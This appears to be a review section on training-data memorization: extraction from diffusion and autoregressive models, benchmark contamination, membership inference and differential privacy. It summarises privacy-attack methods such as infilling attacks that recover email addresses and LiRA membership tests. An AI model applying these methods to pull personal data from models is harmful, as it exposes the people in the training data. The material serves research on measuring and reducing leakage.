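Most language models predict tokens in order, and most image generators remove noise, so comparing text with images usually also compares two training methods. Diffusion language models make it possible to separate the effect of the training method from that of the data type. In the most common kind, training hides some of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. To generate text, the model starts with hidden tokens and fills them in over several steps.

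*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) trained diffusion models on Wikipedia text split into single characters. The models began copying their training text after a number of training steps proportional to the size of the training set, as image diffusion models do.

*Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data* (Pham, Zaki and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn to correct randomly replaced tokens. With a small training set, the model restored damaged training passages but altered even the correct tokens in unseen ones. As the training set grew, its performance on training and unseen passages converged. The larger model needed more data for this to happen.

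*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two models with 1.1 billion parameters each, one trained by diffusion and the other trained to predict tokens in order. Both had the same data, tokenizer and computing budget. They were then trained for one pass on a public archive of emails from the energy company Enron.

The researchers gave the models the 100 tokens before each of 3,000 email addresses. They counted an address as extracted if the model had at least a 50% chance of producing it exactly within 10,000 tries. By this measure, they extracted 213 addresses from the ordinary model and 16 from the diffusion model. Both models had the same ratio of training tokens to parameters, so the ratio can't explain the thirteenfold difference. Luo and colleagues report 15.6 billion training tokens, or about 14 per parameter, although their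 stated computing budget would normally be enough to train on about ten times as many.

The diffusion model produced those 16 addresses when it filled in one token at a time, and none when it filled in a whole address at once. Suppose two missing words are equally likely to be "New York" or "Los Angeles". A model that picks both words at once will produce "New York" a quarter of the time and "New Angeles" just as often. If it picks the second word after seeing the first, it will produce "New York" half the time.

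Luo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the order of filling in tokens is fixed and more correct context never makes the right tokens less likely, then using more steps never makes an exact copy less likely. In LLaDA-8B, a larger diffusion model, the number of extracted addresses rose from 9 with one step to 179 with one step per token.

A test that supplies only the preceding text favours models trained to continue text from left to right. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, fine-tuned LLaDA-8B on 10,000 passages from the Pile in five passes, then revealed 50 tokens of each 100-token snippet. LLaDA reproduced 0.18% of the snippets when all 50 tokens came from the start, and 0.41% when 25 came from each end. When the revealed tokens were scattered at random, it got 56% of the missing tokens right but completed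 only 0.37% of the snippets exactly.

Wang and Asokan also fine-tuned two diffusion models and Llama 2 7B on Enron emails. They recovered these shares of the email addresses:

| Information the attacker uses | Llama 2 7B | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text before the address | 35.9% | 16.3% | 2.9% |
| Text before it to generate 16 candidates, then text after it to choose one | 49.9% | 23.4% | 4.7% |
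| Text on both sides, with only the address hidden | Not tested | 40.5% | 10.8% |

In the first test, LLaDA leaks less than half as much as Llama 2. Given the text on both sides of an address, LLaDA recovers more addresses than Llama 2 does from the preceding text alone. But Llama 2 again recovers more than LLaDA when the attacker uses the following text to choose among Llama 2's outputs. The third test also reveals how many tokens each address contains, which a real redaction might conceal. LLaDA filled in only 1.4% of the addresses before fine-tuning, so guessing explains little of its result.

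Luo and colleagues' matched pair of models is better evidence about the training method, because the models in the table also differ in design and earlier training data. Diffusion training clearly reduced extraction when the pair was prompted with preceding text. Wang and Asokan's results suggest that prompting with text on both sides would narrow the gap between the two models, but nobody has reported that test on this pair.

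Fill-in-the-middle training is a less drastic change in method, but it also affected memorization at a fixed ratio of training data to parameters. Von Arx and Dieudonné found that their two models performed almost equally well on eight standard tests, so general ability probably doesn't explain the difference in exact copying.

### Image models that predict tokens

Some image generators work much like language models. An encoder turns each training picture into a sequence of tokens, the model learns to predict them, and a decoder turns predicted tokens back into a picture. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) tested three families of these models, all trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. VAR predicts whole grids of tokens, from coarse to fine, and RAR predicts one token at a time. MAR is a hybrid that uses a small diffusion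 model to generate its tokens.

They ran every training image through each model and kept the five in each category that the model predicted best, 5,000 in all. They then gave the model the first part of each image's token sequence and let it generate the rest. A generated image counted as a copy if it scored at least 0.75 on SSCD, a measure of visual similarity computed by a trained network.

| Model | Parameters | Images per million parameters | Passes through the data | Images extracted |
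|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR-d30 | 2.1 billion | 610 | 350 | 698 |
| RAR-XXL | 1.5 billion | 850 | 400 | 36 |
| MAR-H | 942 million | 1,360 | 400 | 5 |

None of the extracted images matched its original token for token, so the usual criterion for text would have reduced the count for VAR-d30 from 698 to zero, even though the images are visibly copies. The method produced no copies of images outside the training set.

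The model with the fewest images per parameter copied the most, but it was also the largest, and the three models predict tokens in different ways. Kowalczuk and colleagues extracted nothing from smaller versions, including a VAR with 1 billion parameters and a RAR with 955 million. They extracted five images from MAR-H, which is about the same size, even though it has a diffusion component. These counts therefore don't show that predicting tokens leads to more copying than diffusion at the same size.

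The VAR paper contrasts the 698 images it extracted in 5,000 attempts with 50 extracted from Stable Diffusion in 175 million attempts. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, which reported the Stable Diffusion experiment, counts 94 or 109 images, depending on the criterion. Whichever count is used, the tests are too different to compare, because Stable Diffusion received only a caption, whereas VAR received part of the image.

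Membership inference gives a closer comparison, because Kowalczuk and colleagues also applied it to eight diffusion models trained on ImageNet. At a 1% false positive rate, their attacks identified about 25% of the training images for the VAR with 1 billion parameters and 26% for the RAR of similar size. The figure was 3.4% for MAR-H and at most 6.4% for the diffusion models, the largest of which had 1.06 billion parameters.

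Those attacks were tailored to each type of model. A simple attack used the same way on every model identified 2.2% for that VAR, 3.4% for the RAR and 1.6% for MAR-H, but about 1% for the diffusion models, which is no better than chance. Predicting tokens therefore seems to leave clearer evidence of which images a model trained on, but identifying a training image doesn't show that the model can reproduce it. The models also differed in their encoders and how long they were trained, and Kowalczuk and colleagues say that a fully controlled comparison was impossible.

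VAR-d30 and RAR-XXL had five extracted images in common. If each had memorized images at random, the expected overlap would be about 0.02 images. Many of the extracted images had unusual backgrounds, which may have helped a model identify a particular picture from its first tokens.

### Extraction rates side by side

The table below gives memorization rates for different media. Some are shares of the training items tested, but the rate for the small diffusion model is the share of its outputs that were copies. The Stable Diffusion rate comes from images selected for being heavily duplicated. An asterisk marks a rate that can't be compared with any other in the table. The two OLMo rates can be compared with each other, as can the two for email addresses. Data-to-parameter ratios can be compared only if they have the same unit.

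| Medium and model | Ratio | What counts as a copy | Measured rate | Copies in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, Llama 3.1 70B | 214 tokens per parameter | 50 exact tokens | 0.6% of random passages* | Unknown |
| Web text, OLMo 3 7B | 857 tokens per parameter | 32 exact tokens | 1.0% of sequences | Unknown |
| Code, OLMo 3 7B | 857 tokens per parameter | 32 exact tokens | 1.8% of sequences | Unknown |
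| Email addresses, ordinary model with 1.1 billion parameters | About 14 tokens per parameter, as reported | Exact address | 7.1% of 3,000 addresses | Unknown |
| Email addresses, diffusion model with 1.1 billion parameters | About 14 tokens per parameter, as reported | Exact address | 0.5% of 3,000 addresses | Unknown |
| Photographs, diffusion model with 83 million parameters and 630 training images | 7.6 images per million parameters | Much closer to one training image than to any other | 2.7% of outputs* | Usually 1 |
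| Photographs, VAR-d30 | 610 images per million parameters | SSCD score of at least 0.75 | 0.05% of training images* | Unknown |
| Pictures, Stable Diffusion | 180,000 images per million parameters | Small distance or visual inspection | 0.03% of 350,000 images* | Mostly 100 or more |

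## Benchmark questions in the training data

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. Contamination is the presence of those questions or their answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may be able to recite a test item, score higher on it than it otherwise would, or both. For example, a model may recite a maths problem that it might have solved anyway. It may also have learned to prefer the right answer to a multiple-choice question even if it can't recite the question.

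Raising a benchmark score can take far less memorization than reciting a passage verbatim. On many multiple-choice benchmarks, the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability. If it gives the right option 45% and a wrong one 55%, a single stored bit in favour of the right option doubles its odds and reverses the choice. By comparison, reciting 50 tokens of prose takes about 200 bits.

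### More training text and the score

A large corpus seems to make contamination harmless. Ten thousand questions of 50 tokens each are half a million tokens, or one part in 30 million of Llama 3's training text. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, tested this with models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 40 billion tokens of web text. They mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks and removed near-duplicates. Then they inserted some questions 4, 12, 36 or 144 times at random points in the training data and left 10,000 others out. (The paper also gives the third number as 32.)

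These are the accuracies of four models that all had about 20 training tokens per parameter:

| Parameters | Questions left out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

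Including four copies of each question in the training data raised the score by 6 points in the smallest model and by about 16 in the two largest, although the models had the same ratio of training data to parameters. The 774-million-parameter model gained more than the smallest even though it had six times as much training text, so each question made up a sixth as large a share of that text. With 144 copies, the gain was smaller in larger models, but only because every model scored near the maximum on the included questions and the larger models did better on the questions left out of the training data.

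The gain shrank when Bordt and colleagues added training text without changing the model. For the smallest model, 12 copies of the benchmark questions raised its score by 18 points at 40 tokens per parameter and had no detectable effect at 300. The gain at 20 tokens per parameter was 15 points, so the decline wasn't entirely steady.

To see whether forgetting explained this dilution, they trained the smallest model on 20 tokens per parameter of ordinary text, inserted all the questions during the next 20, and then continued training without them. After another 20 tokens per parameter, every group of inserted questions still had an inflated score. After 100, none did, even those inserted 144 times. This forgetting required new text. When they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, the model's advantage in predicting the inserted questions levelled off above zero.

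"Forgotten" here means that any remaining effect is too small to detect. Bordt and colleagues say that differences of one or two points fall within their margin of error. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) used a similar design and also found forgetting, but the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after training on another 100 tokens per parameter.

They also inserted four copies of each question from four benchmarks partway through the training of a larger model, OLMo-7B. Its scores rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that rise had disappeared after 25,000 further updates. About 2 points remained on two of the benchmarks, and the other two showed no significant effect. The forgetting curve matched that of a 1-billion-parameter model when the researchers allowed OLMo-7B, which is 5.9 times larger, 5.9 times as many tokens. So the ratio that seems to matter is the number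 of new tokens per parameter after the last copy.

If large models also needed 100 new tokens per parameter to forget benchmark questions, Llama 3.1 70B would need 7 trillion, nearly half of its training data. Llama 3.1 405B would need about 40 trillion, far more than all of its training data. Models should need less new text to forget questions that were repeated fewer times, and nobody has tested the rule at these sizes. Still, diluting the questions with other text probably protects small models' scores from contamination better, because developers train small models on more tokens per parameter.

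Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. The fraction of an early update that survives is:

surviving fraction = (1 − η₁λ) × (1 − η₂λ) × (1 − η₃λ) × …

Here η is the learning rate at each later update and λ is the decay strength. With η at 0.0003 and λ at 0.1, about 5% survives 100,000 updates. In the experiments, models forgot the questions faster than this formula predicts. Bordt and colleagues therefore used the formula as a cautious estimate for large models and concluded that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. The estimate assumes that λ is 0.1 and does not address how much the model retained from the other 90%.

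### Test questions in the Hubble models

Wei and colleagues inserted questions from several benchmarks into the training data of the Hubble models. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three of them: PopQA, which asks for facts, and HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense. Exact recitation of Wikipedia passages began to improve only at 16 copies. The passages were longer than most test questions, but the comparison suggests that a benchmark score can rise with far fewer copies than an extraction test needs to detect memorization.

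When Wei and colleagues inserted only some of a benchmark's questions into the training data, the models answered the remaining questions about as accurately as models trained without any inserted questions, apart from small gains on PopQA and in some HellaSwag tests.

On WinoGrande, contamination could even lower the score. Its questions come in pairs that differ by a word or two, which changes the answer. For example, one question might be "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too big", and its twin would end in "too small". The researchers inserted only one question from each pair into the training data. The models then did worse on the twins than on new questions, presumably because they had memorized the answer to the inserted question.

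Changing the format caused a similar problem. Models that had trained on WinoGrande questions as multiple choice did worse on fill-in-the-blank versions of them than on unseen questions, and more copies in the training data could lower accuracy further. Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and these models did no better than guessing on the originals. But this is weak evidence about stronger models, because an 8-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on the same amount of text without contamination scored 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

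Scores on benchmarks that require a written solution may take more copies to rise. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) varied the number of copies of MATH, a set of competition problems, from 0 to 3,162 in the training data of models with 34 million to 344 million parameters. Scores improved sharply at around 100 copies, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

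### Why real contamination is harder to dilute

Enlarging a real web corpus may add copies of a benchmark question along with clean text, whereas a dilution experiment adds only clean text. Bordt and colleagues searched 100 billion tokens of web text for their 44,000 questions. Most had no substantial match, and the rest usually had fewer than ten matches. If five copies in 100 billion tokens became fifty in a trillion, the question's share of the training text would stay the same, however high the ratio of training data to parameters rose.

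*Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search tool for web-scale text, found benchmark questions that originally came from web pages, some that online quizzes had reused, and others that blogs and papers had quoted as examples. Most of the contaminated entries included the answer. The extent of contamination varies greatly, though. *WinoWhat* (2025) cites a search that found only 1.1% of WinoGrande's validation questions online.

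A model may also see copies of benchmark questions late in training. Developers usually fine-tune a model on questions and answers after its main training, and little training follows that could make it forget what it memorizes at that stage. Bordt and colleagues did not test fine-tuning.

Rewording makes contamination harder to remove, because filters generally look for matching strings of words. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) lists 36 benchmark items that an exact search missed but a search allowing changed words flagged. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's later training data for items with the same content as test questions but different wording. They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 and Qwen models on such items. Scores rose even on questions the models had not trained on from the same benchmark, and at realistic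 levels of contamination the rise was about as large as with exact copies.

This differs from the Hubble result, perhaps because fine-tuning concentrates on a few examples and the models were more capable. It also means a benchmark's unseen questions aren't always a reliable baseline. If contamination raises the score on them too, subtracting that score underestimates the total effect.

### Qwen and MATH-500

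In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model completed any of the 100 problems in LiveMathBench, a newer set.

A high ratio did not prevent this. Wu and colleagues say that Qwen models were trained on up to 36 trillion tokens. If Qwen3 8B was trained on all of them, it had about 4,500 tokens per parameter, more than twice as many as Llama 3 8B. Its base version still completed 32% of the problems.

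The effect on scores is harder to establish. These results come from greedy decoding without the usual chat formatting, so they understate what some of the models can do:

| Model | MATH-500 problems completed from the first 60% | MATH-500 problems solved | LiveMathBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 72.2% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Not tested | 43.6% | 3% |
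| Qwen3 14B, base model | 43.6% | 74.0% | 11% |
| Qwen3 14B, after further training | 7.4% | 74.0% | 9% |

Qwen's score fell from 72% to 7% on the new problems, but Llama's fell by an even larger factor. The new problems are evidently much harder, so the drop can't be used to measure contamination.

Problems from two years of the same contest are more closely matched. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition, and none from 2025. Its average accuracy over 16 attempts fell from 18.3% on the 2024 problems to 6.9% on the 2025 problems. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also fell, from 5.4% to 0.4%, which again suggests that the later problems were harder. Thirty problems are too few to separate the effect of memorization from that of difficulty.

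The dispute matters because other researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 even when reinforcement learning rewarded its answers at random. One explanation is that the training brings out useful habits the model already has, such as working through a problem in code. Wu and colleagues argue that it brings out memorized answers instead. They generated new arithmetic problems and found that only correct rewards produced steady improvement. In their view, this rules out mathematical ability as the reason random rewards helped on MATH-500.

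That conclusion is too strong, because a habit that helps with competition problems may not help with long decimal calculations. Qwen also improved more than Llama on the new arithmetic when the rewards were correct, which the researchers take as a sign of stronger mathematical ability. Qwen had probably memorized much of MATH-500 and was also good at maths.

### SWE-bench and its replacement

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported problem in a public Python project. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used GPT-5 to probe its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for memorized solutions. All three reproduced parts of the original fix or problem description for some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini reproduced the description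 and the exact code change. OpenAI published examples but did not report how often this happened.

Some evidence also pointed to an effect on scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible because the tests required details missing from the instructions. In one case, the model's reasoning included the software version in which the missing detail had appeared. If prior knowledge explained all 31 solutions, it would account for 6.2 percentage points of the score. However, that knowledge could have come from public release notes rather than the benchmark.

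The benchmark also had flawed tasks, which lowered scores. Of 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed, at least 59.4% had serious flaws, most often tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which had shown less contamination in its probe, with no model reproducing a complete fix.

The best pass rate on that replacement rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the replacement's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests rejected correct solutions and others accepted incomplete ones, so the errors could raise or lower a score.

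### Better evidence than recitation

Reciting a distinctive test item is strong evidence that a model trained on a copy of it, but it doesn't show how much the copy raised the model's score. In the table of maths results, further training cut the share of problems whose text Qwen3 14B could complete from 43.6% to 7.4%, while its score stayed at 74.0%. The later model may just be less likely to continue a question instead of answering it, so its low completion rate is weak evidence that it had forgotten the problems.

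Testing for even partial recall of a benchmark requires a comparison with similar tasks outside it. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models named the right file for up to 76% of SWE-bench tasks. They also did so for up to 53% of tasks from projects outside the benchmark, so memorization of the benchmark explains at most part of their success.

The best way to measure how training on benchmark questions affects a score is to insert randomly chosen questions into the training data and leave others out, as in Hubble. Outsiders can't do this with a finished commercial model, but they can write new questions of equal difficulty, or alter old ones and check that the changes haven't made them harder.

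Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, altered SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the problem descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near each bug, while keeping the programs' behaviour the same. As a check, they applied the same changes to 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4 mini:

| Model and tasks | Original tasks solved | Altered tasks solved |
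|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 110 newer tasks | 17.3% | 17.3% |

The unchanged score in the last row suggests that the alterations did not make the tasks inherently harder. This evidence is limited because GPT-5.4 mini solved only 19 of the newer tasks. If its score had fallen by the same proportion as on the older tasks, it would have solved four or five fewer.

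Memorized solutions may not explain the whole drop on the old tasks, either. Renaming files and functions hurt performance most, but it also keeps an agent from using ordinary knowledge of a popular project, which a human programmer would use too. In one task from Django, a widely used web framework, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 after the changes but reached the same fix.

Chen and colleagues also found signs of memory for more than 65% of the tasks in every model they probed, including details of the fix or the tests for more than 18%. Yet the models kept between three-quarters and nine-tenths of their original scores on altered tasks that lacked the familiar names and code.

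## Personal data and tests of whether a record was used

A language model can expose personal data through extraction or through membership inference, in which someone who already has a record works out whether the developer trained on it. That fact alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model on its cancer patients' notes, anyone who can tell that the training data included a person's notes learns that the person has cancer.

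Membership inference also needs much less memorization than extraction does. It can work if the model predicts a record slightly better than it would have without training on it, whereas extraction requires confident predictions of nearly every token. In experiments on web text without duplicates by Morris and colleagues, membership inference scored 0.97 on some models, where guessing would score 0.5, but the researchers could not extract any passages from those models.

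### A scaling law for the average record

Their attack, one of the simplest possible, classifies a record as training data if the model's loss (its prediction error) on that record is below a cutoff.

The paper prints their scaling law, the formula that predicts the attack's score, in terms of capacity divided by dataset size. With the published constants, it matches the paper's own predictions only if the ratio is the other way up, and the paper doesn't state the unit for dataset size. If the unit is passages of 64 tokens, as in the experiments, the law can be rewritten in terms of r, the number of training tokens per parameter:

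score ≈ ½ × [1 + 1.34 ÷ (1 + e^(0.52r − 1.13))]

The predicted score is close to 1 when r is near zero and falls to 0.51 at 10 tokens per parameter. When Morris and colleagues tested the law on two larger models, its largest errors were at 3.2 tokens per parameter, near the steepest part of the curve.

For current language models, which have ratios of 100 or more, they conclude that a loss-based attack cannot produce a statistically significant result. This conclusion applies to the average record in data without duplicates, and to an attack that uses the same cutoff for every record. Using a single cutoff is a serious weakness, because a standard licence notice has a low loss even in a model that was not trained on that copy, while a poem in a rare dialect may have a high loss in a model that was trained on it.

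### Judging each record against itself

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested a stronger attack called LiRA, which allows for how predictable each record is:

1. Train many reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of documents, so that about half of the models have seen any given document.
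2. Measure every reference model's loss on the document, and keep the models that saw it apart from those that didn't.
3. Measure the target model's loss on the same document and calculate which of the two groups it fits better.

They trained more than 4,000 reference models on web text and used 128 for each attack. Their score is the chance that the attack ranks a random training document above a random document from outside the training set, so 0.5 is again guessing. These are the results for models trained for one pass on 20 tokens per parameter:

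| Parameters | Score |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.59 |
| 85 million | 0.70 |
| 140 million | 0.68 |
| 302 million | 0.69 |
| 489 million | 0.55 |
| 604 million | 0.65 |
| 1,018 million | 0.55 |

At this ratio, the law of Morris and colleagues predicts a score of 0.5 for the simple attack. The two studies use different scores, but LiRA clearly detects a weak signal where the simple attack should fail. Hayes and colleagues expected roughly equal results for all model sizes because the ratio was the same. They suggest that small differences between training runs may explain part of the variation.

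Repeating data raised the score at a fixed number of training tokens. A model with 44 million parameters scored 0.62 after one pass through its data and 0.74 after two passes through half of it. The score for a model with 140 million parameters rose from 0.57 to 0.80 over ten passes.

When the researchers trained the 140-million-parameter model for one pass on between 50,000 and 10 million documents, the attack's score peaked at 0.75 with about 1 million documents, or roughly 3 tokens per parameter. It was below 0.7 with both the fewest and the most documents. Morris and colleagues had found small datasets the easiest to detect, but they trained on them for thousands of passes, and a single pass over 50,000 documents hardly trains a model.

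Longer documents and those that came late in training tended to be easier to identify as training data. But retraining with the data in a different order could change the test result for many individual documents.

LiRA, a membership test, ranked documents by how likely they were to be training data, and 713 of its top 1,000 were in the training data, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. Hayes and colleagues then tried to extract those 713 by giving the model the first 50 tokens of each. Even the easiest document to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of producing the next 50 tokens. A successful membership test is therefore poor evidence that anyone could get the text out of the model.

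An outsider can't easily run LiRA on a commercial model because it requires training many similar models on similar data. Attacks that need less computation have reportedly scored around 0.8, but Hayes and colleagues explain that many of those tests compared training documents with newer ones, so an attack could succeed by detecting signs of a document's date. In properly matched comparisons, these attacks often barely beat guessing.

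### Biographies with a known number of copies

The law also assumes that no data is duplicated. Wei and colleagues tested the effect of duplicating personal records, using the biographies they inserted into the Hubble training data. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, or about 60 per parameter, a simple loss-based attack scored 0.54 on biographies that appeared once, close to the law's prediction of 0.5. The score rose to 0.65 with four copies, 0.90 with 16 and 1.00 with 64.

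They also tried to recover missing details. Each biography describes an invented person through nine details, such as nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth and a random identification code. Suppose an attacker wants to know which university Dora Sloan, one of these invented people, attended. The attacker might have the whole biography up to that point, only her name and nationality, or only her name.

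An attacker with most of the record succeeded close to 100% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, once the biography had appeared 16 times. At about 100 tokens each, 16 copies would make up 16 billionths of the training text. Accuracy was much lower when the attacker had only the name. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern for real court cases from the European Court of Human Rights. So the people most able to use the model against someone are those who already know a lot about that person but may still lack an important detail, such as a former employer or the owner of a leaked database.

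Prompting with the name alone probably works badly because the model has memorized the biography as a fixed sequence of words, most of which the shorter prompt leaves out. When Wei and colleagues trained a model of the same size on differently worded versions of each biography, attacks using only the name became more accurate when there were many copies. Removing exact duplicates would miss these rewordings, which may be more dangerous than exact copies because a stranger usually starts with a name.

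Models leaked less from chat logs. Wei and colleagues added conversations under random usernames to the training data, then asked the models which of ten descriptions fitted a given user. Accuracy was close to chance. When given a description and asked to choose among ten usernames instead, the models were right up to 34% of the time for chats with 64 copies.

Removing a record from a trained model is difficult. The researchers tried three unlearning methods, which adjust a model to remove chosen material, on half of the biographies and book passages that had appeared 256 times. All three also damaged what the model had learned from the other half, which it was supposed to keep.

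### Fine-tuning on private data

Companies often fine-tune a large model on a small private dataset, such as customer emails. The model then has far more parameters than there are training tokens, the reverse of the usual ratio, so the argument that the data cannot fit in the model no longer applies.

In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith fine-tuned several models on a million sequences of 128 tokens, in a single pass. For Pythia 1.4B, that is about 0.09 tokens per parameter. At 4 bits per token, the data contain about 500 million bits, a tenth of what the model could store at 3.6 bits per parameter. They used the standard 50-token extraction test and left out sequences that the model could already complete before fine-tuning. The last column of the table concerns a method for predicting memorization:

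| Fine-tuning data | Sequences memorized | Share of memorized sequences found in the riskiest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.015% | 95% |
| Old books | 0.053% | 98% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.31% | 74% |
| Source code | 2.6% | 33% |
| Chatbot conversations | 4.1% | 7% |
| Enron emails | 4.6% | Not tested |

The model memorized less than 5% of each dataset word for word, even though it had enough capacity to store all the data. The ratio of training data to parameters therefore doesn't guarantee memorization when it is low or prevent it when it is high. At the same ratio, the model memorized emails at about 300 times the rate of web pages.

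Repetition within the fine-tuning data explains much of the difference. Borkar and colleagues compared memorized sequences with others that were about equally easy for the base model to learn. In one group of mathematical pages, eight-token runs from the memorized continuations typically occurred about 4,700 times elsewhere in the dataset, compared with 35 times for the others. Emails and chatbot conversations contain a lot of templated text. Testing for exact completion of 50 tokens also misses short details. For example, Wang and Asokan recovered more than a third of the email addresses they tested from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B.

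In the Qwen2.5 family, the memorization rate grew as the number of parameters raised to a power between 0.39 and 0.83, depending on the data. The rate was 4 to 16 times as high at 14 billion parameters as at 0.5 billion. The largest model also memorized 93% to 95% of the sequences that the smallest had memorized.

To predict which sequences a model will memorize, the researchers used the base model to measure how well each sequence compresses, how well the model already predicts it, and how much a single training step on it reduces the loss. They trained a classifier on these measurements and the results of one fine-tuning run, then used it to rank a million new sequences by their risk of being memorized. The classifier also worked fairly well on other kinds of data and other model families, so a company might not need its own trial fine-tuning run.

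The classifier was least useful for conversations, which are among the data most likely to be private. Since 4% of conversations were memorized, the riskiest 1% could have included at most about a quarter of the memorized ones, but it included only 7% of them. Removing the riskiest 10% before fine-tuning Qwen2.5 1.5B eliminated memorization of web pages and books in the test. For conversations, it reduced the memorization rate from 4.9% to 2.9%, while removing a random 10% reduced it to 4.5%.

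### The worst-placed record

An attack's average accuracy can make a model look safe even when some people in the training data have no protection. Suppose the training data contain one record from each of a million people, and an attack identifies 1,000 of those records with certainty but can only guess about the rest. If it is tested on all million records and another million that weren't in the training data, where it can also only guess, it would be right about 50.03% of the time, barely better than chance.

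The developer can't reliably tell whose records are exposed. Exposure depends on how many copies and near-copies of a record exist, when they last appeared in training, and how the record is worded. Removing duplicates, adding other text and placing sensitive data early in training reduce the risk for most records, but they don't set an upper limit on it for any particular record. A guarantee for each person has to cover the most exposed record, even a very unusual one at the end of training, and hold against an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset.

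### How differential privacy limits one record's influence

Differential privacy is a guarantee of this kind. It compares training with a record and training without it. For every possible record and every set of possible results, the probabilities must satisfy:

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the record) + δ

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the odds of any result, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If both were 0, the record would have no influence.

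With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. A membership attack that wrongly flags 1% of outside records can catch at most about 7.4% of the training records. Someone who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a record was used can become at most 88% sure. These limits apply to any attack, including those not yet invented. Neither the number of parameters nor the amount of training data appears in the inequality, so a given ε sets the same limits at 0.09 tokens per parameter as at 10,000.

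Developers usually achieve this by changing the training step. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of records, where a gradient is the direction in which to move the parameters to reduce the loss. Private training first calculates a separate gradient for each record and shortens any that exceeds a fixed length C. It then adds random noise to the total:

step direction = (sum of shortened gradients + noise) ÷ number of records in the batch

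Even a very unusual record can change the sum by no more than C, and the noise is large enough to obscure a change of that size. Each step still leaks a little information, so the developer chooses the amount of noise based on the total possible leakage over training.

Adding noise for privacy reduces accuracy less on a huge web corpus than on a small fine-tuning dataset, where the developer may need privacy most. With the same noise in the sum, the average over 500 records is 1,000 times as noisy as the average over 500,000.

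### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. At its release, it was the largest open-weight language model with a differential privacy guarantee. The dataset had 13 trillion tokens, or about 13,000 per parameter. Google trained the model on 2,048 of its AI chips for 100,000 updates, each on about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so training used each sequence about four times on average. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2, with δ of about one in 9 billion.

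The researchers ran the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million training samples and found no exact copies and none within a 10% edit distance. All the Gemma models that Google had trained without differential privacy showed some memorization on this test. But the paper doesn't report results for a non-private model of the same size trained on the same data. A model this small with this much data might have memorized very little anyway, so the test can't show how much of the result is due to the noise added for differential privacy.

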